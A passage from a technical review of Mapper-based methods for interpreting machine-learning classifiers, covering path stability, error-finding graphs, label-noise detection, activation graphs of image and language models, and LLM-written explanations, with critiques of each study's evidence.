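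On an evenly filled grid with 50% overlap and one cluster per cell, neighbouring cells share half their photographs, so the smallest distance between two nodes is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.667. Changing the grid from 40 by 40 to 41 by 41 would then give a bound of at least 0.667, for distances that must lie between 0 and 1.

### A stable value doesn't mean a stable path

A simpler argument does give a guarantee for paths. If the nodes stay matched one to one and no Steinhaus distance changes by more than 0.01, counting a missing edge as a distance of 1, then the largest distance along the most stable path also changes by at most 0.01. This is because the old graph's most stable path gets worse by at most 0.01 in the new graph, and the new graph's most stable path is at least as good. The same argument with the graphs swapped shows that the value can't fall by more than 0.01 either.

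Small changes in edge values can still change which photographs appear along the path. Suppose the best route from sneakers to boots goes through high-top sneakers and has a worst edge of 0.50, while another route goes through sandals and has a worst edge of 0.51. If the first value rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, the best value is still 0.50 and the stability score is unchanged, but the reader gets a different explanation, with sandals in place of high-top sneakers.

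The preprint calls the paths automatically stable, which seems to overlook this difference. Its conclusion leaves open how the stability theorem relates to changes in the data, the cover or the lens. The 2025 version omits the claim of automatic stability.

An analyst can look for near-ties by removing the middle nodes of the best path and searching again. If the next path is almost as stable, the analyst should show both paths. Near-ties are quite likely on a regular grid, where many neighbouring cells overlap by similar amounts.

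### Are the paths insensitive to Mapper's settings?

The preprint also says that accounting for overlap makes the analysis "largely insensitive" to Mapper's settings. Its experiment can't support this claim because it shows results for only one group of settings. The 2025 paper leaves the sentence out.

A short calculation shows that the claim is wrong for the overlap setting. The table gives the Steinhaus distance between neighbouring cells of an evenly filled grid, with one cluster per cell.

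| Overlap | Cells side by side | Cells that meet diagonally |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| One third | 0.800 | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.857 |

Every row uses the same data and model. If the analyst ignores edges above 0.9, all the diagonal edges remain at 50% overlap and none at one third. A path whose worst edge is 0.667 would be ordinary in one graph but could not occur between neighbouring cells in another. It therefore makes little sense to compare stability scores from graphs with different overlaps.

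The claim is more plausible for the number of bins. On an evenly filled grid, the distances in the table don't depend on the number of cells, so the worst-edge value could stay about the same while the path gets longer or shorter. But UMAP's layouts are far from even, and smaller cells can split or remove nodes.

With the released code, someone could test this properly by rebuilding the clothing graph with 30, 35, 40 and 45 bins per side, several overlaps and several values of ε, keeping the same two shoes as the ends of the path. If most of the paths passed through similar photographs, the claim would be reasonable for this dataset, even though the stability scores would differ.

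## Using the graph to find the classifier's errors

A path search starts with two groups that the analyst has already chosen. To find where the classifier goes wrong, the analyst can colour each node of the same graph by the share of its inputs that the model misclassified, as long as the inputs have true labels. Several linked nodes with high error rates suggest a group of similar inputs on which the model fails, perhaps for a common reason.

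A confusion matrix, the usual summary of a classifier's errors, counts how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. It might show that the model labelled 100 ankle boots "sneaker". A graph coloured by error might show that 60 of them are low-cut boots in one region and 40 are white-soled boots in another, which could be two separate problems.

Colouring the graph by true label also helps find errors. If the model gives nearly every input in a node the same class but a few have a different true label, either the model has made mistakes or the labels are wrong. Someone has to look at the inputs to find out which.

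High error rates can also arise by chance, especially in small nodes. Suppose a model is wrong 15% of the time, about as often as Saul and Arendt's clothing model, and its errors fall at random. A node of ten inputs then has a 5% chance of containing four or more errors. In a graph with 1,000 such nodes, about 50 would have an error rate of at least 40% by chance alone. Nodes also overlap, so one misclassified photograph can raise the error rate of several neighbouring nodes.

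The best protection is to find a group in one part of the labelled data and measure its error rate in another part. This requires a way to decide which new inputs belong to the group, since the nodes contain only the inputs used to build the graph.

### Putting the error into the lens

Colouring doesn't change the graph, so a node can still mix inputs that the model gets right with inputs that it gets badly wrong. *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) separates the two kinds of input by making prediction error part of the lens. The paper calls a group of similar inputs with similar, large errors a failure mode.

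The example classifier is a convolutional neural network, a kind of deep network suited to images, that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. After training on 60,000 clean images, it classified 99.05% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 40.45% on noisy copies of the same test images, each made by flipping a random 25% of the pixels.

The clean and noisy test images together made 20,000. Carlsson and colleagues divided them into fifths and built five graphs, each from 16,000 images with a different fifth held out. The lens has four values:

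- the image's position along the direction in which the data vary most,
- the probability of the predicted digit,
- the probability of the true digit, which measures the error (the lower it is, the worse the prediction), and
- the true digit itself, which keeps different digits in different nodes.

For the clustering step, they compared images by 9,472 activations from the network's hidden layers. They left out the ten final outputs because these contain the same probabilities as the lens. They then grouped the images using single linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering, with a cut-off based on the distribution of distances.

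An edge got more weight if its two nodes had similar errors, and a standard algorithm then divided the graph into tightly linked groups. A group counted as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%. Four of the five graphs had 41 failure modes each, and the fifth had 37. On average, a graph's failure modes together held 4,937 of the 16,000 images, and only about ten of those were clean.

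The lens was designed to produce high-error groups, so finding them is no surprise. A better test is whether the groups help with new images. The lens needs an image's true digit, which is unknown for a new image, so Carlsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each failure mode to recognise images like its members. When one of these classifiers recognises an image, the method replaces the network's prediction with the true digit of that failure mode.

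| | Accuracy on held-out fifths, about half clean | Accuracy on 10,000 newly noised images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 69.40% | 41.14% |
| With logistic regression | 75.45% | 59.57% |
| With a linear support vector machine | 75.83% | 60.47% |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33% | 48.34% |

The gain of 19 percentage points in the last column probably overstates how well the correction works on unfamiliar digits. Carlsson and colleagues made the newly noised images by adding fresh noise to the same 10,000 test digits, so most of those digits had already appeared, with different noise, in the data used to train the correction.

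The held-out fifths are a fairer test, because each digit had only one noisy copy there, and a copy in the held-out fifth played no part in training. The best gain was 6.43 points over all the images. Only 0.32% of the images the support vector machines picked out were clean, so nearly all the gain came from the noisy half, where it amounts to about 13 points. That is still a substantial improvement, and it confirms that the failure modes are partly systematic.

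The gain doesn't show that the graph was necessary. The correction was trained on thousands of labelled noisy images, while the original network was trained on none. Carlsson and colleagues don't report two obvious comparisons: training one linear classifier directly on the same activations and labels, without Mapper, and retraining the network with noisy images. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the errors into 40 or so groups.

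### Looking inside a failure mode

The groups can also suggest why the model fails. Carlsson and colleagues compared three failure modes of the digit 5 with a group of fives that the network classified correctly. In all three failure modes, the network's top answer was 8. In one it still gave the true digit a fair probability, while in another it often suggested 2 or 3 as well.

They ranked the 128 units in a late hidden layer by how much each one's behavior differed between a failure mode and the correctly read group. For the top five units, they drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a unit's activation. Two units seemed to detect features of a 5, and their maps were often completely blank in the failure modes, meaning that the unit did not respond to the image. In the worst group, the two units' maps were blank for 82% and 92% of the images. Other units seemed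 to detect an 8 and often responded to noise that closed the loops of a written 5.

This explanation of the mistake is plausible and specific, but it rests on people's interpretations of saliency maps. Nobody tested it by adding a few pixels to close the loop of a clean 5 and running the network again.

*Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, adds a neural network that predicts how much electricity a steel furnace will use. For numerical predictions, the correction subtracts a failure mode's average error from each prediction. This helps only if the errors mostly go in the same direction. If half the predictions in a group are too high and half are too low, the correction makes some of them worse.

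The correction was "far less impressive" for the furnace than for the digits. Inspecting the failure modes was more useful because it linked particular materials in the furnace to bad predictions. In a real application, where nobody has added the errors on purpose, a lead like this may be the most one can expect.

### Splitting the data where predictions differ

Fibres of Failure needs the true label of every input in the graph. In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) developed a method that needs labels only for the training data. They use the probability of each class as a lens and call their graph a Reeb network, after the Reeb graph that Mapper approximates.

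When they tried ordinary Mapper with a fixed grid over all the probabilities, most of the graphs broke into tiny pieces. Their method instead splits the data only where the predictions vary. It also needs a similarity graph, which links each input to a few similar ones. They linked each image to its five nearest neighbours, measured by the neural network's hidden activations.

1. Smooth the predictions, so that linked inputs have less abruptly different values. With *P*₀ as the table of original probabilities, each round computes *P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *α*)*P*₀ + *α* *D*⁻¹*A* *P*ₜ. Here *A* records which inputs have links and *D* how many each one has, so *D*⁻¹*A* averages over an input's neighbours. With *α* = 0.5, an input's new value is half its own prediction and half its neighbours' average. After five or ten rounds, rescale each class's values to run from 0 to 1.
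2. Take a connected group of inputs and find the class whose values vary most within it. Cut that range into two halves of equal length, and extend one slightly so that they overlap.
3. Split each half into its connected pieces, using the links in the similarity graph. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on any piece that is still larger than a chosen size.
4. Merge any piece with five or fewer inputs into a neighbouring piece with similar predictions.
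5. Build the graph from the pieces, as Mapper does from its clusters. If a part of the graph has five or fewer nodes, add an extra edge from it to a nearby part.

In a demonstration with 1,000 points in three classes, the first round of splitting gave two pieces and the second gave seven. Splitting until no piece had more than 20 points gave 247 pieces.

The extra edges in step 5 make the picture easier to read, but they don't represent shared inputs. A path that uses one isn't a chain of overlapping groups, so anyone tracing paths through a Reeb network should keep these edges separate from the others.

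Smoothing has a similar side effect. Suppose the model gives one photograph a sneaker probability of 0.9 and gives all its neighbours 0.1. After one round of smoothing, the photograph's value is 0.5, and it may well end up in the same node as its neighbours. This helps find errors because Liu and colleagues draw each node as a pie chart of the original predicted classes, so a node with several colours contains similar inputs that the model classifies differently.

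The two most influential settings are the size at which splitting stops and the amount of overlap, and the analyst chooses both by looking at the resulting graph. In a test on Amazon products, Liu and colleagues saw the same confusions between categories with size limits from 100 to 200 and overlaps from 0.5% to 1.5%. Larger overlaps mixed the classes.

### Estimating errors without knowing the answers

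The Reeb network also gives a score for how likely each prediction is to be wrong. For example, a prediction of "sneaker" is suspicious if the nearby training examples are all ankle boots.

Liu and colleagues first expand the nodes back into individual inputs, keeping only the extra edges and the similarity links between inputs in the same node. They give each training input a weight of 1 for its true class, then spread these weights along the links for 10 or 20 rounds, using the same averaging formula as before. They estimate the error of a prediction as one minus the share of the input's final weight that belongs to its predicted class.

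For example, a new photograph might have four neighbours, three of them training images of ankle boots and one of a sneaker. After one round, it has a boot weight of 0.375 and a sneaker weight of 0.125, so boots have three quarters of the total. If the model predicted "sneaker", the estimated error is 0.75. Further rounds also count training images that are more links away.

Liu and colleagues compare this score with simpler ones based on the model's probabilities. They evaluate each score by its AUC, the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen non-error. An uninformative score would have an AUC of 0.5.

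| Data | What the score should detect | Reeb network | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class demonstration | Wrong predictions | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Variants of the BRCA1 gene | Wrong predictions | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays | Wrong labels | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The Reeb network does better in every row. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the network's score uses the labels of nearby training examples, which the model's probability for an input doesn't use directly. A closer comparison would spread the same labels over the original similarity graph, without building a Reeb network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar error estimates, but argue that theirs has the advantage of a map on which a person can see the reason for each estimate.

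### Mislabelled cars and overlapping product categories

They took a neural network trained on a large collection of photographs and retrained only its last layer on Imagenette, a much smaller collection with ten easily distinguished classes. In the part of the Reeb network where the model mostly predicted "gas pump", they found seven training images labelled "cassette player" that were photographs of cars. They guess that the pictures came from advertisements for cars with a cassette player.

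Anyone can confirm this finding by looking at the pictures, but it would have been hard to reach from a list of the model's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer 100 times, the model usually reproduced the wrong labels, so on average only 1.3 of the seven images counted as mistakes.

In all 100 Reeb networks, most of the seven images still lay close together and near images of another class, and in 74 networks all seven did. None of 10,000 random sets of seven images met the same conditions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because only the final predictions varied, while the hidden layers and the similarity graph built from them stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also chose the conditions to describe a group they had already found.

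They tried two other ways of finding such images. A grid-based Mapper graph of the same data had ten large pieces, one for each class, and didn't reveal the mislabelled cars. About 28% of the images were in tiny pieces or discarded as noise, but they tried only one group of settings for this graph. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, also found confusing images of cassette players, but took almost four hours, compared with about a minute for the Reeb network. Nobody counted which method's top 30 images contained more real mistakes.

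The model had to sort 39,747 Amazon computer products into ten categories, using customer reviews and records of what people bought together. The Reeb network showed heavy mixing between "Routers" and "Networking Products", and between "Data Storage" and "Computer Components". The product listings showed that this was because many of the networking products in the mixed areas were modems and wireless access points, and much of the storage was internal drives, which are also computer components.

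The mixing persisted when Liu and colleagues switched to a more advanced model, and when they ran it on an older version of the dataset. They conclude that better algorithms are unlikely to help much unless someone improves the categories. Their way of assigning labels may have contributed to the mixing, at least in the newer dataset. They went through each product's list of categories from the most general to the most specific and took the first match, so a router also listed under networking products would get the broader label.

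A Reeb network can also compare two models by using the probabilities from both as lenses. Liu and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the more accurate ResNet on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Both recognised a screwdriver when the handle and tip were clearly visible, but AlexNet often failed when only the tip or part of the handle showed, or when a person was using the tool. A developer learns more from this than from the difference in overall accuracy, although again the descriptions come from people looking at selected pictures.

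### Checking suspect labels against experts

The chest X-rays provide the best outside test of the method. The public dataset has 112,120 images, and its creators obtained the labels by automatically searching radiologists' reports, so many labels are wrong. In another study, experienced radiologists relabeled 810 of the test images. They found that 222 of the original labels were wrong about whether the image was normal or abnormal.

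Liu and colleagues find suspect labels by comparing each prediction's estimated error with its apparent error according to the original label. If the nearby training images support the model's prediction but the label contradicts it, the label may be wrong. The label may also be wrong if it agrees with the prediction but most of the nearby training images don't.

The method flagged 265 of the 810 images, and the radiologists' labels confirmed 138 of them. Picking 265 images at random would have found about 73. The method is useful for deciding which images an expert should look at first, but nearly half of the flagged images were false alarms, and it missed 84 of the wrong labels. The training labels came from the same automatic search, which probably limits how well any method based on them can do.

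### Variants of a cancer gene

The results for BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of cancer, are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 variant records from ClinVar, a public database. They used an existing neural network to predict how each variant changes the gene's activity, then trained a logistic regression on half the records to classify variants as harmful or not.

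Liu and colleagues used the estimated errors to correct the model, reversing a prediction whenever its estimated error was larger than its probability. Accuracy on the test half rose from 78% to 86%. The method did not use the test labels, but duplicate records may have inflated this gain. ClinVar's summary file usually lists each variant twice, once for each of two versions of the reference genome, and they used records from both versions without mentioning any removal of duplicates. If they kept the duplicates, about half the test records had a near-identical record with the same label in the training half, and spreading labels between neighbours would work better than it would on new variants. Splitting the data by variant instead of by record would show whether the gain depends on these duplicates.

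They also found that, in the part of the gene they studied most closely, 70% of the variants predicted to be harmful were insertions, deletions or duplications, compared with 6% of those predicted to be harmless. This makes biological sense, because adding or removing DNA can garble everything that follows it, while changing a single letter often affects only one building block of the protein. These percentages are for the corrected predictions, though, so they don't describe exactly what the original classifier had learned.

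Finally, Liu and colleagues looked at 2,031 cases, spread over 771 nodes, where their own error estimates were badly wrong. Of these nodes, 662 contained at least one variant whose evidence was conflicting or inconclusive. (They give this as 81%, but 662 out of 771 is 86%.) They suggest that unreliable labels caused the bad estimates, but to support that they would need to show how often the other nodes contain such a variant. If 10% of all variants had doubtful evidence, a node of 20 randomly chosen variants would have an 88% chance of containing at least one.

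### Finding the words behind accurate predictions

People can't take in a node of text at a glance, as they can a row of shoes, because it may contain hundreds of long documents. In *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning*, Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023) summarise nodes by their important words. They concentrate on the nodes where the model does well because they think these show what it has learned to detect.

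Their main model reads cancer pathology reports and predicts, among other things, which of 66 possible sites in the body the cancer started in. They trained it on about 236,500 reports. They then ran it on training reports several times, each time randomly switching off half the connections to the final layer, and averaged the results. The lens combines the true site, the average probabilities of the true and predicted sites, and a two-dimensional summary of each report's text. The clustering step groups reports with similar activations in the layer before the output.

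As in Fibres of Failure, putting the true class in the lens ensures that every node contains only one class. For each site, Spannaus and colleagues took the nodes with an accuracy above 97% and collected the words in their reports. They scored each word *x* by its average squared distance to its *K* nearest neighbours among all the words in reports of that class:

*d*²(*x*) = (‖*x* − *X*₁‖² + … + ‖*x* − *X*ₖ‖²) / *K*.

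The distances are between word embeddings, which are lists of numbers the model learns so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. A low score means the class's reports contain many words close to the scored word, and Spannaus and colleagues treat the lowest-scoring words as the most important.

The published word lists for breast and prostate cancer are not very convincing. Each has 25 words, and they share 11, including "absent", "obvious" and "marked". Neither list contains "breast" or "prostate". Spannaus and colleagues point out that "htn", short for hypertension, and "kb", which they link to the protein NF-κB, have known connections with both cancers. But a word on both lists can't help the model tell the two cancers apart. The breast list also includes "barrett", which usually refers to a condition of the oesophagus.

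The score may explain this, because it measures how common words like *x* are in the reports of a class, not how the model responds to *x*. One could test whether the model relies on a word by deleting it from the reports and checking whether the predictions change. Spannaus and colleagues don't report such a test, so their evidence from outside the graph is mainly medical studies about a few of the words.

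They repeated the analysis on a public dataset of 3,387 messages from four online discussion groups about atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. The word lists for space look sensible and include "moons", "neptune" and "landers". For atheism, the result depended on the number of neighbours *K*. With *K* at about 300, the top words were mostly email addresses and names of people who posted often. With *K* at about 600, they were words such as "hatred", "victims" and "adultery".

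Spannaus and colleagues prefer the second list because readers can understand it without going back to the messages, but the first may be more useful for finding errors. A model that recognises atheism by who is writing would fail when new people joined the group, and choosing the setting with the more sensible words could hide that problem. Removing the names and addresses from the test messages and measuring the accuracy again would show whether the model depends on them.

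They also compared their method with LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-attribution methods, which score how much each feature (here, each word) contributed to a single prediction. The comparison was about stability, meaning how much an explanation changes between similar documents of the same class. For a document *X*, with *g*(*X*) as its explanation, they calculated the largest value of

‖*g*(*X*) − *g*(*X*′)‖ / ‖*X* − *X*′‖

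over nearby documents *X*′ with the same label. They did this for 500 documents from each dataset and reported the maximum, so lower is more stable.

| Data | Spannaus and colleagues | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology reports | 0.0013 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Discussion groups | 0.246 | 0.561 | 0.902 |

Their method has the lowest value on both datasets, but a method that gave every document in a class the same list of words would score zero, the best possible value, whatever the model was doing. The values also depend on the scale of each method's word scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make its value ten times smaller without changing the ranking of the words. Spannaus and colleagues don't mention putting the three methods on a common scale.

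To look for errors more directly, Spannaus and colleagues suggest also extracting words from the graph's low-accuracy nodes, which could reveal wrong labels or traits that misclassified documents share. They also think the model is likely to misclassify the messages in some small pieces of the atheism and religion classes that are cut off from the rest of the discussion-group graph. Counting the errors in each piece, preferably on messages the model had not seen in training, would be enough to check this.

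## Applying Mapper to a model's internal representations

Some of the error-finding methods above group inputs by their hidden activations, but their lenses include the model's predictions. An analyst can instead take both the points and the lens from a hidden layer. The graph then shows which inputs have similar activations at that layer, regardless of what the model predicts for them.

Applying Mapper to a model's activations goes beyond model induction because it requires access to the model's interior, but it can reveal differences that don't appear in the outputs. Two models can make identical predictions from quite different activations, and a layer may separate two kinds of sneaker even though later layers discard the difference. A gap in the graph is therefore weak evidence about the predictions. To explain a prediction, an analyst still has to check whether the difference affects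 the output.

### Choosing the layer and the vectors

Most image and language models compute many activation vectors per layer for each input, so the analyst has to choose which ones become points in the graph.

A convolutional network computes one vector for each of many overlapping patches of an image. At a middle layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, the patches form a 14 by 14 grid, which gives 196 vectors per image. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) picked one of these vectors at random for each of 300,000 photographs, excluding those at the edge of the grid. Each point in their graph represents a patch, and a patch from a photograph labelled "rugby ball" may contain a player's face, a player's leg or only grass.

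A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, computes a vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors depend on context, so "since" gets a different vector in each sentence. An analyst can study how a model treats a word by taking the vectors at that word, or how it classifies whole texts by using the vector for a special marker at the start of each text. Models like BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, usually make their predictions from this marker's vector.

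### The vector's norm as a lens

The usual lens for activations is the norm, or length, of the vector:

‖*x*‖ = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²).

The L2 norm of a layer's activation vector measures how strongly the layer responds to an input. It ignores the vector's direction, so (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a norm of 5, and Mapper's clustering step has to separate them.

Using the activation norm as the lens limits which paths can exist. If the overlap is 50% or less, only neighbouring intervals overlap, and clusters from the same interval share no inputs, so each step on a path moves one interval up or down in norm. A path between two groups with the same norm therefore has to pass through stronger or weaker activations and come back, however close the groups are. Some of the changes along the path may reflect the norm more than the difference between the groups.

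In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) tried six lenses on a text classifier, including the norm and two random directions. The random directions are a useful control because structure that also appears with them doesn't depend on a carefully chosen lens.

The clustering step needs a distance between vectors. Rair and colleagues used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It treats (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical, whereas the straight-line distance between them is 12.7.

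When DBSCAN uses straight-line distance, its ε setting has to suit the scale of each layer's vectors. Rathore and colleagues set ε automatically by sorting the distances from each vector to its fifth-nearest neighbour and finding where the curve bends sharply. This gave 1,750 at one layer of InceptionV1 and 260 at the last layer they studied. They also built graphs with ε fixed at 1,000 for every layer. At the last layer, this is nearly four times the automatic value and may merge separate clusters. At the other layer, it is little more than half the automatic value and may discard many vectors as noise.

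### Branches and loops in TopoAct

TopoAct is an interactive tool for exploring these graphs. Rathore and colleagues built graphs for nine layers of InceptionV1, with 70 intervals, three amounts of overlap and the two ways of setting ε. For each node, a user sees photographs from the three most common classes and a synthetic picture. The program makes this picture by adjusting random noise until it produces activations similar to the node's average.

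At one middle layer, Rathore and colleagues found a node of 381 vectors whose most common classes were rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. Two branches leave this node. The synthetic pictures along one branch look like animal legs, and the photographs there are mostly of dogs and horses. The pictures along the other look like distorted faces, and the photographs there contain people, although the class names often don't suggest it. The researchers conclude that the activations divide at this node into leg features and face features.

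This is a good example of something the class labels would have hidden. But the conclusion relies on how people interpreted blurry synthetic pictures and whole photographs, even though each vector came from a single patch. Showing the patches would be a more direct check.

They also found loops, and suggest that while branches separate different features, some loops bring together different parts of the same kind of object. In one loop, six nodes of dogs and foxes seem to respond in turn to fur, noses, ears and eyes. But small loops can be artefacts of Mapper, so a later Mapper tool for language models, described below, leaves loops out.

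Rathore and colleagues checked whether the leg and face branches were real by using PCA to reduce about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region to two dimensions. The vectors from the branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. This is evidence that the two groups are real, but it doesn't test whether they join at that node, which depends on Mapper's settings. The published demonstration includes six graphs of the same layer, so readers could check whether the fork also appears in the other five.

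The TopoAct paper then applies its tool to ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for the study. In the last layer, a node containing both horses and deer splits into one branch of horses and one of deer. No earlier layer shows such a clear split, so the paper concludes that the graph reveals where the network begins to tell the two animals apart.

The fork between horses and deer does not establish that the network first separates them at that layer. The graph with this fork has 40 intervals and 20% overlap, while a similar fork between frogs and cats, at the same layer, comes from a graph with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. If the settings affect which forks appear, a missing fork in an earlier layer is weak evidence that the network has not yet separated the animals. Training a simple classifier to tell horses from deer using each layer's activations would be a better test.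 If it succeeded at an earlier layer, the network had separated the animals before the fork appeared.

### The last layer of a text classifier

Rair and colleagues studied RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it (training it further) to label tweets as offensive or not. Five people had labelled each of the 10,753 tweets in the dataset, so the dataset also shows how much they disagreed. The researchers built the graphs from the final-layer vector of the start marker in each test tweet.

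In more than 98% of the graphs' connected components, at least 90% of the members had the same predicted class. The match with the human labels was weaker for tweets the annotators had disagreed on. Rair and colleagues take this to mean that the model fits even ambiguous tweets into orderly regions.

The 98% figure is less surprising than it sounds because the model computes its prediction from this same vector, so tweets with nearly the same vector will almost always get the same prediction. The figure also counts components, not tweets, and a cluster needed only two members, so two similar tweets could form a perfectly pure component. The weaker match with human labels is largely expected from a model that makes more mistakes on ambiguous tweets.

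The graph is more useful for locating those tweets. A UMAP picture of the same vectors shows the offensive tweets as one compact group, while the Mapper graph divides them among several linked regions whose tweets an analyst could read separately.

### Explainable Mapper

*Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model, GPT-4o, to write short explanations of the graph and then check how stable they are, so that people don't have to read every sentence in a node. The 2026 version adds a comparison with a newer model and a study with experts.

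The points are word vectors from one layer of a language model, and the lens is their norm. A user can ask for an explanation of five things:

| Element | What it is | What the explanation should describe |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A cluster of words with similar vectors | What the words and their sentences have in common |
| Edge | A link between two nodes that share words | How usage shifts from one node to the other |
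| Path | The shortest chain of nodes between two chosen nodes | How usage changes along the chain |
| Component | A connected piece of the graph | A broader theme |
| Trajectory | A series of edited sentences leading from one node to another | Which edits move the word to a different part of the graph |

Yan and colleagues call the parts of the system that write and check explanations "agents", though they follow fixed prompts and don't plan. The agents can summarise one element, compare two of the same type, or perturb the input sentences by making small changes to them.

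To explain a path, Yan and colleagues give GPT-4o the sentences from each node in order. They ask it to act as a linguist and describe in at most 50 words how usage shifts, develops or stabilises, then give three keywords. The prompt is in a supplement.

GPT-4o does not receive the activation vectors, so it can describe the sentences that the graph groups together but has no direct evidence of why their vectors are similar. The prompt also asks for an "evolution" over time, although the nodes are ordered only by their position on the path. A language model asked for a progression may well find one in any series of sentences. Shuffling the middle nodes and asking again would show how much the explanation depends on the real path.

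### A path for the word "since"

Yan and colleagues studied how BERT separates two meanings of "since", which can refer to time ("I've lived here since May") or give a reason ("since it was raining, we left"). They fine-tuned BERT-base on 4,282 labelled examples to sort prepositions by their role in a sentence, and built a Mapper graph for each of the model's 12 layers.

In layer 1, the nodes containing "since" mix its causal and temporal meanings. In layer 6, these nodes form a path with mostly causal uses at one end and temporal uses at the other. According to the explanation of this path, "since" first marks events after a point in time, then shifts towards causal and conditional uses. By layer 12, "since" appears in three separate components, together with other words that have the same labels.

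The human labels support the main part of the explanation, and they are stronger evidence than GPT-4o's summary alone. But "since" doesn't normally introduce a condition, so a reader should check the sentences before accepting that part of the explanation. A node in the middle of the path may also contain clear examples of both meanings, with no sentence whose meaning is in between.

The separation in layer 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan and colleagues built the graphs from the same words they used for fine-tuning, which trained the model to separate those words by label. Graphs built from held-out sentences would show whether the model separates the meanings of "since" in general.

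### How the system scores an explanation

The path explanation for "since" received a consistency score of 0.8. The system calculates this score in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five altered versions of each sentence by rephrasing it or changing one word, always keeping the word under study.
2. The system computes the word's vector in each altered sentence. It keeps an altered sentence only if this vector's average distance to the node's original vectors is below the average distance between the node's members.
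3. GPT-4o writes a new explanation from the altered sentences, using the same prompt as before.
4. MiniLM, a small language model, converts both explanations into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so two identical explanations score 1.

The score measures whether GPT-4o gives similar answers for similar sentences. Yan and colleagues state that a stable explanation can still be wrong. A vague summary such as "these words occur in economic contexts" could score well because it would fit almost any version of the sentences.

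The second step makes the test easier because it discards the edits that move a word far from its node, which are the ones that could reveal what the model responds to. The rule for staying in the node is also fairly strict. Some of the original words would fail it, because the members' average distances to one another can't all be below the overall average. The altered sentences that pass are likely to be typical, so they do little to test the explanation on unusual cases.

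The score may also miss a reversed order, even though order is much of what an explanation of a path should describe. The sentences "usage shifts from time to cause" and "usage shifts from cause to time" contain the same words, so their vectors are probably similar.

It is also hard to know whether a score of 0.8 is high. Any two explanations from the same prompt share a style and a subject, so explanations of unrelated nodes might score well above zero. Scoring some unrelated pairs would give users a baseline, which one of the experts in the study asked for.

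### Testing a word's position by editing sentences

A path contains real sentences that differ in many ways at once. A trajectory is closer to an experiment because GPT-4o turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another through small edits, ideally of one word each. The system then runs the language model on every version and attaches the word's vector to the nearest part of the graph.

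One trajectory follows "about" through 13 intermediate sentences in layer 12. The word starts in a component for approximate amounts ("about 20 minutes") and moves to one for topics ("about the car repair"). It reaches a third, for causes of a feeling or thought, when "some thoughts" becomes "doubts". Someone could test whether that last change has the same effect in other sentences.

Trajectories can also show that an explanation is wrong. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o suggested that two nodes containing "until" differed because one involved precise times. But two of the edited sentences with precise times were attached to the other node, so Yan and colleagues rejected the explanation. The switch happened when "until" moved from early in the sentence to near the end, and they suggested that word position might matter.

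In the supplement, a different trajectory for "until" switches components when the phrase "have to" appears, which suggests a different possible cause from the first trajectory. Each edit builds on all the earlier ones, so the last edit before a switch may only have completed a change that earlier edits began. One could test whether "have to" matters by adding it to many sentences, changing nothing else, and counting how often "until" switches components.

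### What the experts accepted

Six researchers in language technology and related fields, none of whom had used Mapper before, tried the 2026 version in 90-minute sessions. Yan and colleagues list 26 episodes in which an expert used the agents to interpret part of a graph. The experts confirmed 19 explanations and rejected three. Sorting the episodes by element shows a difference that the total hides:

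| Element | Episodes | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Components | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Paths | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Edges | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts confirmed 15 of 17 explanations of groups, but only four of nine explanations of how one group changes into another. These numbers are small, but the difference may be because paths between groups are harder to check. One expert couldn't decide about a long path because checking it meant visiting every node to look for evidence.

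Experts who had already formed a specific idea confirmed four of seven explanations, while the others confirmed 15 of 19. People without a clear expectation may accept a fluent summary too easily.

In one rejected case, the explanation said that one component was about "abundance or lack" and the other about "scarcity". The expert found this meaningless, although its consistency score was 0.92. Disagreeing with it led him to look more carefully at the sentences, and he found that his own idea, island countries versus land countries, didn't fully fit either.

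### Comparing graphs of different layers

Each layer has its own graph, and a node in layer 6 doesn't automatically correspond to one in layer 7. Yan and colleagues compare layers by following the same words through them, as they did with "since". In BERT-base without fine-tuning and in ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, they found that related words such as "grow", "grew" and "growth" are apart in early layers and gradually come together in later ones.

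Nodes from different layers are sets drawn from the same inputs, so an analyst could also match them by Steinhaus distance. Suppose a node of 20 words in layer 6 splits into nodes of 12 and 8 in layer 7. The distances are 1 − 12/20 = 0.4 and 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, and both new nodes are easy to trace back to the old one. For an image network, the matching works only if the analyst follows the same part of each photograph through the layers.

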